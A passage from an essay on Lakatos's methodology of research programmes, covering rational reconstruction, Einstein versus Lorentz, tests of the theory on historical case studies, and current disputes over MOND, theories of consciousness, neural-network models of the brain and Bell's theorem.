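To apply the test, a historian first writes a rational reconstruction, as Lakatos did for Prout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requires both a theory of rationality and an account of the problem as the scientists saw it. Lakatos uses "internal history" for the part that such a reconstruction can present as reasonable, and "external history" for the explanation of the rest by psychological or social causes. His example of external history is the disappearance of Mendelian genetics from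 the Soviet Union, which no theory of rationality will explain. Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's, had gained control of Soviet biology and persecuted the geneticists.

Lakatos's boundary between internal and external history depends on the historian's theory of rationality, whereas historians usually separate the history of ideas from the history of institutions. Planck disliked his own first radiation formula of 1900. A follower of Popper has to treat his dislike as a mood, because the formula was bold and testable. For Lakatos it was a sound objection to an ad hoc change, so it belongs to internal history. Priority disputes can cross the boundary too. If novel predictions matter, it matters whether Copernicans or their rivals first predicted the phases of Venus. It does not matter in the same way whether Adams or Le Verrier predicted Neptune first, since both were working in Newton's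 programme.

The boundary between internal and external history also depends on how the historian describes the scientist's problem. According to the encyclopedia entry, Descartes's theory of whirlpools in a fluid looks fairly rational as an attempt to explain the planets' motions, and much more so if he also wanted to avoid contradicting the Church's teaching that the Earth does not move. The theory avoids the contradiction because Descartes defined motion relative to neighbouring matter, and the Earth is at rest relative to the fluid around it. The Church's influence is an external distortion if his problem was only to explain the planets' motions, but part of an internal problem if he also had to respect the Church's teaching.

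Lakatos allowed internal history to improve on the facts. Bohr may never have thought of electron spin in 1913, but Lakatos wanted the historian to include it in Bohr's programme, because it fitted the original plan, and to put what actually happened in a footnote. Ernan McMullin complained that readers would then find what ought to have happened in the text and what did happen in the footnotes. Kuhn said that no historian would include "a factual report which he knows to be false". Yehuda Elkana, quoted in Nugayev's *Reconstruction of Mature Theory Change* (1999), agreed that Lakatos had the best available theory of method, but thought it could be applied to the history without altering the facts.

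Elkana's position seems the right one for testing the account. An improved history may help to show what a programme's ideas made possible, but it cannot be evidence that scientists reasoned as Lakatos says, because the improvements come from his theory. In *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered*, Nanay (2010) uses Lakatos's framework to argue that historians have to combine the history of scientific thought with the history of scientists, whose motives and actions determine every aspect of it.

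### Einstein's programme and Lorentz's

Elie Zahar's 1973 paper on why Einstein's programme superseded Lorentz's is among the best-known applications of the method. If the Earth moves at speed v through the ether, which Lorentz took to be stationary, light should take different times to go out and back along two equal arms of an instrument, one pointing in the direction of motion and the other at a right angle to it. For arms of length L the times are

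2L/(c(1 − v²/c²)) along the motion and 2L/(c√(1 − v²/c²)) across it.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the difference with an apparatus that used mirrors to lengthen each light path to about 11 metres. The Earth's orbital speed is about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern of light and dark bands by about 0.4 of a band. They found less than a twentieth of that.

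George FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 independently suggested that bodies shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). If L in the first expression shrinks by this factor, the two times become equal. The whole Earth would shrink by only about six centimetres. Einstein later called the contraction an artificial means of saving the theory, and Lakatos listed it as a famous example of an ad hoc hypothesis. The hypothesis did have new content, because a body squeezed in one direction might be expected to split light into two rays, as some crystals do. Lord Rayleigh and DeWitt Brace looked for this effect in the early 1900s and did not find it.

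Zahar argued that the contraction was not ad hoc. In Lorentz's theory, the electric field of a moving charge is flattened along its direction of motion. Lorentz supposed that the forces between molecules also travel through the ether and change in the same way. A solid held together by such forces would contract by exactly the factor required. The contraction then follows from the programme's plan to explain matter in terms of the ether. Nugayev accepts the derivation but thinks the explanation is open to the charge of being artificial unless electromagnetism really is the fundamental theory of physics, as Lorentz and his allies hoped to show.

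By 1905 Lorentz and Einstein could explain the same experiments, so Zahar looked for the difference in their positive heuristics. Lorentz's was to work out how the ether behaves, but the ether's properties had become so peculiar that they gave little guidance. Einstein's required every law of physics to keep the same form for all observers in uniform motion, and new laws to agree with the old ones at low speeds. This gave physicists a fairly definite procedure, which was to take an old law, check whether it met the requirement, and change it if it did not. In 1906 Planck replaced the momentum mv of a moving body with mv/√(1 − v²/c²), which is about half a per cent greater at a tenth of the speed of light. In Zahar's account, the same approach led Einstein to general relativity, and his programme overtook Lorentz's empirically when it explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

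Many leading theorists had adopted relativity by 1911, when Laue published his textbook, so a result obtained four years later could not have persuaded them. Zahar answers that Planck and others could already see the strength of Einstein's heuristic. That explains why they chose to work on relativity, which Laudan calls pursuit, but not why so many of them also came to believe it.

Einstein was also not the only physicist to use the recipe. Poincaré never gave up the ether, yet in 1905 he was already looking for a law of gravitation that would meet the same mathematical requirement. Zahar can reply that Einstein's programme started from the requirement, while in Lorentz's it was a result that physicists had reached with difficulty and had no strong reason to extend. This reply is fair, but it makes the difference between the two heuristics a matter of degree.

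Feyerabend objected that Einstein's programme did not take over all the successes of Lorentz's, as Lakatos's definition requires of a programme that supersedes its rival. Nugayev lists the missing successes, which include the splitting of spectral lines by a magnet, a formula for how the bending of light depends on its colour, and a law connecting the electrical and thermal conductivity of metals. Some of them were recovered only with quantum theory, about twenty years later. The objection is correct about Lakatos's definition but less damaging to relativity, since a physicist could adopt Einstein's account of space and time and still use Lorentz's account of electrons in metals.

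Nugayev's own explanation is that relativity was one part of a larger programme to reconcile mechanics with electromagnetism. Einstein's paper on light quanta, which treats light as arriving in separate packets, came three months before his paper on relativity, and light of that kind does not need an ether. This may well describe how Einstein thought, but it does not explain why others agreed with him, because Planck, relativity's most influential early supporter, rejected light quanta for years.

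*Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* (2002) offers a reason, independent of new predictions and quantum theory, to prefer special relativity to Lorentz's theory. In Lorentz's theory, the laws of the electromagnetic field and the laws of matter share the same mathematical symmetry by unexplained coincidence. In special relativity the shared symmetry has a common cause, because both sets of laws describe things in the same space-time. Physicists could appreciate this well before 1915. If it persuaded them, their choice was reasonable, but Lakatos's definitions leave this reason out because they count only new predictions.

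### Sixteen case studies

Zahar's paper appeared again in *Method and Appraisal in the Physical Sciences* (1976), in which five contributors tested Lakatos's theory on famous episodes. Several of them had studied or taught with Lakatos, and they chose episodes that suited his concepts. The book was therefore hardly an independent test, although Feyerabend wrote a critical last chapter.

Larry Laudan and his colleagues tried to organise a better test. Their 1986 article on "guiding assumptions" restated the theories of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan as separate theses in neutral language, so that a historian could test one of Lakatos's claims without accepting the rest of his theory. The organisers asked scholars to compare selected theses with episodes they knew well. Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan published sixteen of these case studies in *Scrutinizing Science* (1988).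 The cases ranged from Galileo's support for Copernicus to plate tectonics and polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be contaminated.

One thesis was that scientists judge guiding assumptions largely by their success in making novel predictions. The studies did not support it as a general rule. Henk Zandvoort examined nuclear magnetic resonance, in which atomic nuclei in a magnetic field absorb radio waves at characteristic frequencies. He argued that the programme owed much of its standing to its usefulness to other scientists, above all chemists who wanted to find the structure of molecules. Lakatos's account leaves out this kind of success because it considers how programmes compete, not how one can serve another. Other episodes support Lakatos. Henry Frankel had argued in 1979 that geologists accepted continental drift once observations confirmed the idea that new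 sea floor spreads outward from ocean ridges. That idea had led to the prediction of matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge.

Another group of theses concerned what scientists do when guiding assumptions run into empirical difficulties. Kuhn's claim that they blame their own skill found little support, but the claim he shares with Lakatos, that they are willing to leave difficulties unsolved for years, found more. Betty Jo Teeter Dobbs's study of Newton counts against a third thesis, that difficulties become acute only when a rival theory explains them. Newton had once explained gravity by the pressure of a fine matter filling space. He gave up this explanation after realizing that such matter would slow the planets, whose motions show no sign of resistance, even though he had no other mechanical explanation to replace it.

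The project also tested whether guiding assumptions change all at once. Carleton Perrin studied the chemists who switched from phlogiston to Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen, and found that they often changed their views in stages, over years. This fits Laudan's account better than Kuhn's or Lakatos's.

The project's sixteen studies give good grounds for denying that scientists always require novel predictions, but much weaker grounds for estimating how much such predictions usually matter. Suppose that novel predictions are decisive in half of all episodes, and that four scholars each examine one episode chosen at random. The chance that none of them finds a decisive prediction is 1/2⁴, or about 6 per cent, and the chance that at most one does is about 31 per cent. The real episodes were not chosen at random, since the contributors wrote about subjects they already knew.

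### Is the test circular?

A philosopher who already holds a theory when writing history may find only what the theory leads them to expect. In a passage that Nugayev quotes, Kuhn objected that Lakatos was "creating" the elements of his story rather than selecting them from actual history. Nugayev similarly objects that a philosopher can use hindsight to describe the hard core so that a given experiment seems to confirm the winning programme.

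In 2001, Joseph Pitt presented a related difficulty as a dilemma. If philosophers start with a thesis and look for a case to illustrate it, they may have shaped the case to fit. If they start with the case, they have no good reason to generalise from it.

Lakatos admitted that all history has some theoretical bias. He had said the same of observation in physics, and physicists still get results they do not want. Historians do too, as Lakatos's mistaken account of Einstein and Mercury shows. Historians could use Einstein's papers to correct it because they do not need Lakatos's theory to read a date on a letter. Bias is a greater danger for claims such as "the programme was degenerating by 1924", which nobody can check without first applying the theory. Restating each thesis in neutral words, as Laudan and his colleagues did, reduces this danger, although someone still has to decide what counts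 as a guiding assumption.

Agnes Bolinska and Joseph Martin (2020), in *Negotiating History*, argue that bias in choosing and describing cases is a problem for every kind of inquiry. They think a harder question is whether a historical episode, however carefully described, can support a general claim at all. They answer that it can if the features the philosopher cares about give a reasonably complete causal account of how the episode turned out. In one of their examples, a philosopher who wants to use the 1919 eclipse to show how evidence supports a theory should ask whether the outcome depended on the evidence or on accidents such as the weather and Eddington's reputation. This requirement is useful because, to meet it, the philosopher has to investigate the external causes that Lakatos left to others. Nanay, in *Internal History versus External History*, similarly holds that historical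 explanation needs both internal and external history.

The test is also circular in a second way, which is harder to avoid. Lakatos ranked theories of rationality by whether they are progressive, the same standard his own theory recommends for science, so it is not surprising that his theory did well. He noted that other theories usually do worse when applied to themselves, since nobody can prove inductivism by induction. But meeting its own standard gives a theory only modest support, and a critic who values accurate description more than surprising predictions could use the same history and prefer Kuhn.

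### One method for every period?

The test also assumes that a single standard applies to Copernicus, Lavoisier and Einstein. Feyerabend denied this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on historicism, the disagreements of the 1960s and 1970s led people to doubt whether a general theory of scientific rationality exists or is needed. For example, medical researchers now require that neither patients nor doctors in a drug trial know who received the drug, but it would be unfair to condemn a physician of 1700 for not following this rule. Researchers adopted it after learning that patients may improve because they believe they are being treated, and that doctors' expectations can affect their reports.

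Hakob Barseghyan (2015), in *The Laws of Scientific Change*, accepts that methods vary and looks for constant laws in how they change. He describes a scientific community by its "mosaic", the set of theories it accepts and methods it uses at a given time. His main laws can be put as follows:

1. A theory or method stays in the mosaic until others replace it.
2. A community accepts a theory only if the theory meets the standards that the community actually uses at the time.
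3. A community adopts a method only when the method follows from theories it accepts and other methods it uses.

The third law fits the drug trials, where a discovery about patients led to a new rule for testing. It may also explain the mixed findings on novel prediction. Barseghyan argues that modern scientists have required confirmed novel predictions mainly from theories that change the accepted view of what the world contains or how it is built. On this view, French scientists accepted Newton's theory in the 1740s, after the expeditions to Lapland and Peru had confirmed its prediction about the Earth's shape. He holds that theories that introduce nothing so new can be accepted without a confirmed novel prediction. If Barseghyan is right, Lakatos wrongly applied to all science a demanding standard that was common in the physics he studied.

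The second law shows how hard it is to make a claim that covers every period and is still informative. As first stated, the law could not be false, because Barseghyan defined a community's method as whatever standards it uses in accepting theories. In 2017 Paul Patton, Nicholas Overgaard and Barseghyan replaced it with a version that specifies what follows when a theory meets the standards, when it fails them, and when the assessment is inconclusive, in which case the community may or may not accept the theory.

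Even a correct set of such laws would serve a different purpose from Lakatos's theory. Historians could use the laws to explain why Soviet biologists accepted Lysenko's doctrines, if those doctrines met the standards in force at the time. But historians would need a further standard to say that the biologists were wrong to accept them.

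## Present-day verdicts in physics and the sciences of mind

Historians apply Lakatos's definitions to Copernicus or Bohr with hindsight. Researchers in several fields have recently applied them to unresolved disputes, sometimes to programmes they work on themselves. The two sides usually accept most of the same observations but reach opposite verdicts.

### Modified gravity and dark matter

In Newton's theory, a star that circles a galaxy at distance r moves at a speed v given by v² = GM/r, where M is the mass inside its orbit. Beyond the edge of the visible matter M should hardly grow, so a star four times as far out should move half as fast. Astronomers find instead that the speed stays roughly constant. Most of them attribute this to dark matter, an unknown kind of matter that gives off no light. According to Duerr and Wolf, it makes up about 85 per cent of all matter in the standard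 model of cosmology, but nobody has detected it except through its gravity. Le Verrier reasoned similarly when he kept Newton's law and added an unseen mass.

In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law. His theory, modified Newtonian dynamics or MOND, introduces a new constant of nature, an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Let g be the acceleration that Newton's law gives. Where g is much larger than a₀, nothing changes. Where g is much smaller, the actual acceleration is

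a = √(g × a₀).

The Earth's acceleration towards the Sun is about 50 million times a₀, so the change makes no noticeable difference to its orbit. In the outskirts of a galaxy, however, g falls below a₀. Since g = GM/r², and a body on a circular orbit has an acceleration of v²/r,

v²/r = √(GMa₀)/r, and therefore v⁴ = GMa₀.

The equation no longer contains the distance r, so the speed stays constant. The equation also relates a galaxy's rotation speed to its visible mass. A galaxy with a visible mass of 100 billion Suns should rotate at about 200 kilometres per second in its outer parts, and one with a sixteenth of that mass should rotate at half that speed.

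The constant speeds are weak evidence for MOND, because Milgrom designed the theory to produce them. Duerr and Wolf list several other successes. Galaxies obey the fourth-power law, which is surprising if each sits in a dark halo with its own accidental history. Every bump in a galaxy's light distribution has a matching bump in its rotation speeds, even in faint galaxies where dark matter should almost entirely determine the motion. Duerr and Wolf accept that MOND may predict better than the standard model on the scale of galaxies.

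Whether the fourth-power law counts as new depends on the definition. Brent Tully and Richard Fisher had reported in 1977 that brighter galaxies rotate faster, so the general relation was already known. The law has a stronger claim to being new by Worrall's standard, because an astronomer can set a₀ from one galaxy and must then use the same value for all the others. But Milgrom also chose to make the change depend on acceleration. If it had set in at a fixed distance, the speed would have grown with the square root of the mass instead of the fourth root. To the extent that the known relation guided his choice, it does not independently test his theory.

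In 2020 the astrophysicist David Merritt argued at book length that MOND is a progressive programme by Lakatos's standards and the standard cosmological model a degenerating one, and that physicists should therefore give up the standard model. He treated Milgrom's first formula, the fuller theories built on it and their relativistic extensions as successive stages of one programme. (MOND in its original form modifies Newton's theory, so it has to be extended before physicists can apply it to light or to the universe as a whole.)

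Duerr and Wolf reject this verdict and doubt that the theories form a programme. They find it hard to identify a hard core, because the relativistic versions have little in common except that they all reduce to MOND under suitable conditions. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein listed principles for building such theories, but most came from general relativity or would apply to almost any field theory. Duerr and Wolf also find no positive heuristic. Bekenstein himself wrote that observations, rather than purely theoretical ideas, had mainly driven the work. His theory, TeVeS, met the basic requirements for a relativistic theory of gravity, but it took over twenty years to produce, and cosmological observations then refuted it. A modified version called RMOND fits those observations, but physicists have hardly studied it in other areas, such as black holes. Even Merritt concedes that the relativistic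 versions have not predicted any new facts that observers later confirmed. The later steps therefore fail at least conditions C1 and C4.

The doubt about the core seems the weaker part of this criticism. A defender could state a core as definite as Newton's: accelerations far below a₀ follow Milgrom's formula, and galaxies contain no dark matter. The missing heuristic is a more serious problem, because theorists can learn little from the formula about what a relativistic version should look like. The verdict also depends on the rival chosen. MOND explains more than Newton's theory without dark matter and has made successful predictions. However, it cannot supersede general relativity in Lakatos's sense, because it fails to reproduce established results such as the bending of light and the motion of Mercury.

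A similar question arises for dark matter. Duerr and Wolf admit that the search for dark matter particles has made no positive progress either. Decades of failed searches are a poor record if dark matter belongs to the hard core of modern cosmology. But if it is an auxiliary hypothesis in the belt of general relativity, the searches resemble the one for Vulcan, and the programme still has its many other successes. Merritt's verdict on the standard model is much more plausible if dark matter is part of the hard core.

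Duerr and Wolf think the common complaint that MOND is ad hoc can be made precise without Lakatos. They use Samuel Schindler's account, in which a hypothesis is ad hoc to the extent that neither the theory it rescues nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. Dark matter is less ad hoc by this measure because it does not require changes to well-tested laws. The measure is biased towards what physicists already accept, and Duerr and Wolf acknowledge that it is not a sure guide to truth. Planck's quantum of action was correct despite being ad hoc, and the hypothesised planet Vulcan turned out not to exist although positing it was not very ad hoc. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to accept MOND, but a weaker reason not to pursue it. They think its supporters can fairly ask for a period of grace under Lakatos's standards, though the programme is now more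 than forty years old.

Pairs of stars may offer a more direct test. Two stars like the Sun that are more than about 7,000 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun attract each other with an acceleration below a₀. Dark matter should make no difference on so small a scale, so MOND and Newton's theory predict different speeds. Astronomers using data from the Gaia satellite have reported opposite results, partly because they selected the pairs differently and made different allowances for unseen third stars. This test therefore also faces Duhem's problem, because astronomers dispute its auxiliary hypotheses.

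### A test that two rivals agreed on

In the neuroscience of consciousness, proponents of two rival theories tried to settle such disputes in advance. Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), whose best-known advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many specialised systems can use it.

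In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report an adversarial collaboration between proponents of the two theories. In such a collaboration, opponents agree on an experiment and on how to interpret each possible result before anyone collects the data. The proponents helped design this study, but researchers committed to neither theory ran and analysed it.

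The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials they had to spot two particular targets. When the targets were a face and an object, for example, the letters and shapes were irrelevant to the task, although the participants saw them clearly. This helped separate brain activity due to seeing from activity due to the task. The researchers used brain scans (functional MRI) for 120 people, magnetic recordings from outside the head for 102, and electrodes inside the brain for 34 patients with epilepsy.

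IIT's proponents predict that consciousness depends mainly on the back of the cortex, while in GNWT the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays an essential role.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back; adding the front should not help | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Category in both regions; orientation reliably only at the back; adding the front did not help |
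| How does the brain maintain an experience? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal activity rises when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; a prefrontal response at the start but not at the end |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back, throughout the experience | Prefrontal and specialised visual areas, briefly | Neither pattern on the agreed measure |

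Using the implanted electrodes, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy from activity at the back of the brain, and with about 70 per cent accuracy from activity in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The computer could also use activity at the back of the brain, but not in the prefrontal cortex, to tell which way a face was turned. With the magnetic recordings, its accuracy on face direction from prefrontal activity was 35 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and the signal may have leaked from elsewhere in the brain.

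For the second prediction, 25 of 657 electrodes at the back recorded activity that lasted as long as the image. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded at both the start and the end of the image, as GNWT predicts. The method could detect this pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. The result is a problem for GNWT because a person's experience clearly changes when a picture gives way to a blank screen. IIT had a similar problem with orientation. Information about which way a face was turned faded from the back of the cortex after half a second, even when the face remained visible.

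Neither theory passed the agreed test of synchronisation. The researchers then tried a different measure and found brief connections between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas, as GNWT predicts. This result deserves less weight because they chose the measure after the planned one failed.

### Core and belt in the theories of consciousness

Ferrante and colleagues distinguish each theory's mathematical or computational core from its proposed biological implementation. Their experiment tested only the implementations, and they point out that theorists could change these and keep the core. They also say they followed Lakatos in treating failed predictions as more informative than successful ones. That view is closer to Popper's than to that of Lakatos, who gave most weight to new predictions that succeed.

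Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, describes the structure in more detail, using an earlier report of the same results. In his reconstruction, IIT's core contains its claims about the essential properties of experience, the general physical properties that correspond to them, and the identification of consciousness with integrated information. The exact formula for Φ is outside the core, since Tononi and his colleagues have changed it several times. The prediction about the back of the brain is further from the core because it also requires assumptions about how neurons there are connected. GNWT's core is the claim that conscious information is globally broadcast. To derive a prediction about the prefrontal cortex, its supporters must add that neurons with long fibres do the broadcasting and that these neurons are especially dense there.

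Negro proposes three questions for assessing a result:

- Did the theory predict the result, or did its authors build the theory to fit it?
- How many auxiliary hypotheses separate the prediction from the core?
- How bold is the prediction, in the sense that other theories would not lead one to expect it?

His examples for the first question show how use-novelty can give different theories credit for different old facts. George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters, and they could name only four or five. But if a signal just after the grid vanished told them which row to report, they could name nearly every letter in that row. This suggests that they had experienced more than they could report. The result is use-novel for IIT, which explains it although Tononi did not construct the theory for that purpose. It is not use-novel for Victor Lamme's theory that consciousness depends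 on feedback within sensory areas, because Lamme used the result to motivate his theory. Both theories also explain why people remain conscious without a cerebellum. That fact is use-novel only for Lamme's theory, because IIT was designed to explain it.

Musgrave's comparative definition of novelty would change the assessment again. Researchers inspired by IIT found that the complexity of the brain's activity indicates whether an unresponsive person is conscious. Supporters of GNWT say that their theory explains this finding too. The finding is use-novel for GNWT, but a critic can object that it is not new because a rival theory had already led people to expect it. Negro leaves the choice of definition to whoever builds a formal model of the evidence.

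Strevens's formula for dividing blame illustrates the second question. Suppose a core has an initial probability of 0.5, each auxiliary hypothesis has a probability of 0.8, and all are independent. If a prediction needs one auxiliary, its failure lowers the core's probability to 0.17. If it needs five, the core's probability falls only to 0.40. Negro concludes that the experiment had a limited effect on both theories, because the predictions were far from the cores and several other theories made the same predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that some theories other than GNWT also predict a role for the prefrontal cortex in supplying what people see.

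Anyone who thinks the failed prediction is too far from IIT's core to damage it much should, for the same reason, give the core little credit for the successes. IIT's proponents accept that the prediction about synchronisation failed, but say the results support their claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. Yet they had agreed beforehand that the comparison of how much information each region carries was not a critical test of IIT. GNWT also allowed for the finding that adding prefrontal signals did not help, since on that theory the prefrontal cortex passes information on without adding to it.

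Both sides blamed their failed predictions on auxiliary assumptions in the protective belt. According to Negro, Dehaene cited the limits of the experiment and questioned whether participants had been conscious of the orientations that researchers could not find in the prefrontal cortex. IIT's supporters replied that there were too few electrodes at the back of the brain. They have a point, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this test, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

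Negro judges that both programmes remain progressive for now, because these replies lead to further testable claims. This seems too generous. The claim that more electrodes would reveal the missing synchronisation only repeats IIT's original prediction. Dehaene's reply could add content if he specified how to tell, independently of the prefrontal cortex, when someone is conscious of a face's orientation. Ferrante and colleagues mention a more interesting possible revision of GNWT, in which the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only abstract information such as categories. That would predict which details should be missing from the prefrontal cortex in other experiments, but it would also narrow GNWT's original claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of. Even if the replies contain new predictions, Lakatos also required some of them to succeed.

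The next tests may leave less room for such replies. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice, and its authors include proponents of both theories. Animal experiments can record from single neurons, which the human study did not do, but they require a further auxiliary hypothesis about how an animal's behaviour reveals what it experiences.

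### Kleiner and Hoel's substitution argument

This last assumption is the subject of a more radical criticism. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the usual way of testing theories of consciousness guarantees that they fail. A researcher predicts someone's experience from data about the brain, infers the actual experience from a report or other behaviour, and compares the two. The argument then runs as follows:

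1. Suppose the internal data and the reports are independent, so that the inside of a system can change while its reports stay the same.
2. Suppose also that the theory is informative enough to predict incompatible experiences for some different internal states.
3. Then for any report there are two possible systems that give the same report but have incompatible predicted experiences.
4. A researcher who relies on reports must infer the same experience in both.
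5. At least one of the two predictions therefore conflicts with the inference.

An artificial neural network with feedback loops can have a Φ above zero. Engineers can build another network without loops that gives the same outputs but has a Φ of zero. If outputs are the evidence for consciousness, the evidence is the same for both networks, but IIT's predictions differ. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that, if the data are independent, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

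No experiment can test a theory that defines consciousness as whatever a system can report, because the theory's predictions can never disagree with the reports. Kleiner and Hoel think this may apply to some versions of global workspace theory. It does not apply to the neuronal version in the adversarial collaboration, because that version made a prediction about the prefrontal cortex that failed. The theory's core may be untestable on its own, but supporters made it testable by adding a protective belt of biological hypotheses.

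Kleiner and Hoel consider the objection that Lakatos allowed programmes to survive refutations. They answer that their result still "implies necessarily that a research program is degenerating", because for any prediction there is a substitution that falsifies it. But counterexamples alone do not make a programme degenerating by Lakatos's definitions. Bohr's programme, for example, progressed through a series of refuted models. Kleiner and Hoel's result shows that a theory of this kind will always face anomalies if researchers accept every inference from reports, but not that the theory will stop predicting new facts about human brains.

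A supporter of IIT can also blame the inference from equal outputs to equal experience. In Lakatos's terms, this inference relies on an interpretative theory, which the supporter may reject for artificial networks while keeping it for people. Kleiner and Hoel object that behaviour in animals and machines would then carry no information about consciousness, and that substitutions might be possible even within human brains, for example by magnetic stimulation. The first objection seems too strong, since someone can give a machine's reports less weight than a person's but still give them some. The second would be serious if researchers produced such a substitution. Until then, the argument is best read as a warning that whenever supporters reject reports that conflict with their theory, they give up some of the evidence that could have supported it.

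### Neural networks as models of the brain

Adrien Doerig had earlier helped to develop the version of this argument about networks with and without loops. He is also the first author of *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022), which defends neural networks as models of the brain. "Neuroconnectionism" is the paper's name for the use of artificial neural networks to explain behaviour and brain activity. These networks consist of many simple units, each of which combines signals from others and passes on a result. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network performs a task well.

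They state the hard core as the claim that we can best understand the brain's computations, representations and learning through such networks. Four choices define each network: its architecture, the data it learns from, the objective it learns to meet, and the rule that changes its connections. The protective belt contains hypotheses about particular choices, such as the hypothesis that a network trained to classify photographs is a good model of human vision. A failed prediction counts against the particular model, not against the use of networks in general.

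Neural networks differ considerably from human vision. Changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice can make a network misclassify it. Networks make different errors from people when pictures are degraded, and often perform badly on images unlike those in their training data. The early models also learned from huge numbers of labelled photographs, which children do not need. Critics have argued that networks are therefore poor models of the brain. Doerig and colleagues call these problems "signposts, not roadblocks" because the problems suggest how to improve the models.

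Doerig and colleagues judge the programme "highly progressive", mainly because of how models of vision changed and the discoveries that accompanied those changes. In the early 2010s, researchers found that the layers of networks trained to classify images resembled successive stages of the brain's system for recognising objects. These networks sent signals in one direction only, whereas the brain has many feedback connections. Adding feedback gave a better match to the later part of the brain's response to an image. Researchers then found that networks trained without labels could match the brain about as well as the earlier ones.

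Not all these improvements count equally by Lakatos's standard. Biologists already knew about the brain's feedback connections, so adding them to a network was partly a correction to match a known fact. Researchers often predict a neuron's activity by finding the best weighted combination of a network's units. With thousands of units to combine, a good fit may be due more to the weights than to the network. Testing the fit on new images reduces this risk, but very different networks can still score about equally well. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that a common method of comparing networks with brains sometimes does not distinguish between architectures.

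Two other results are better evidence. Researchers used networks to design images that would strongly activate particular neurons, and when animals saw them, the neurons responded more strongly than they had to natural pictures. Nobody could have tuned the networks to these responses, because the images did not yet exist. Bao and colleagues used a network to arrange objects along a few dimensions, which matched the responses of cells in a part of the macaque brain that recognises objects, including cells whose preferences earlier researchers had been unable to describe. These are new facts on almost any definition, though they support the particular networks more directly than the general claim in the core.

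That claim is very hard to test. Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate practically any function from inputs to outputs. Doerig and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that networks could in principle manipulate symbols, which some critics deny. But if some network can imitate almost any behaviour, almost no behaviour can count as evidence against networks in general. As with Descartes's clockwork, the value of the core then depends on what people discover by following it.

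The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues view the same research less favourably, arguing that the networks' high scores for predicting brain activity may come from incidental features of the images rather than from similar processing. They also argue that the networks explain very few results from controlled psychological experiments on vision. This criticism reduces the number of successes that count in the programme's favour, though it does not show that the programme is degenerating. If a network predicts neurons' activity well only because both respond to texture or background, the match does not support the claim that network and brain recognise objects in the same way.

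Some evidence also suggests that progress in engineering no longer brings progress in neuroscience. Around 2014, the networks that classified images best also predicted brain activity best. Doerig and colleagues report that this was not true of later networks, and that agreement with the brain had declined when measured in a way that respects the order of its visual areas. They conclude that neuroscientists need to build models for their own purposes. The advice is sensible, but a critic could equally cite the decline as a sign that the earlier agreement was partly accidental.

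### Responses to Bell's theorem

The last case concerns a single assumption that one side puts in the core and the other in the belt. Suppose two experimenters far apart each measure one of a pair of particles. Each chooses between two settings and obtains either +1 or −1. Suppose also that hidden properties of the particles determine the results A and A′ that the first experimenter would get with her two settings, and the results B and B′ that the second would get with his, and that neither side affects the other. Then

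A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

is always 2 or −2, because one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The average over many pairs must therefore lie between −2 and 2. Quantum theory allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have confirmed that the average can exceed 2.

No experimenter can use both settings on the same particle, so the argument must also assume that the pairs measured with each combination of settings are a fair sample of all the pairs. Physicists call this assumption measurement independence, meaning that the hidden properties are not correlated with the settings. Most physicists accept it and conclude that the two distant results cannot be independent in the way the argument supposed. Supporters of superdeterminism keep the independence of the distant results and reject measurement independence. On their view, conditions going back to the Big Bang fixed both the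 particles' properties and the experimenters' choices.

Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, reconstructs these responses as two programmes. Measurement independence is the core of the first and part of the protective belt of the second. Kitajima judges the first progressive because the idea that such pairs have non-classical properties led physicists to quantum cryptography and quantum teleportation. Teleportation uses a shared pair to transfer a particle's state to a distant place. Physicists have also chosen settings using light that left quasars billions of years ago, so any hidden correlation would have to have arisen before then. Superdeterminism has not produced a new testable prediction, as some physicists who have built models of it concede.

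Superdeterminists such as Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer answer that nobody is entitled to assume measurement independence for quantum systems. This defends their view as possible but does not supply the missing predictions. A better objection to Kitajima's verdict is that the teleportation predictions follow from ordinary quantum theory. A successful superdeterministic theory would have to reproduce them too, and if it can, they are not evidence against superdeterminism. They show that the other approach gave physicists better ideas about what to try, which is a reason to pursue it but only indirectly a reason to believe it.

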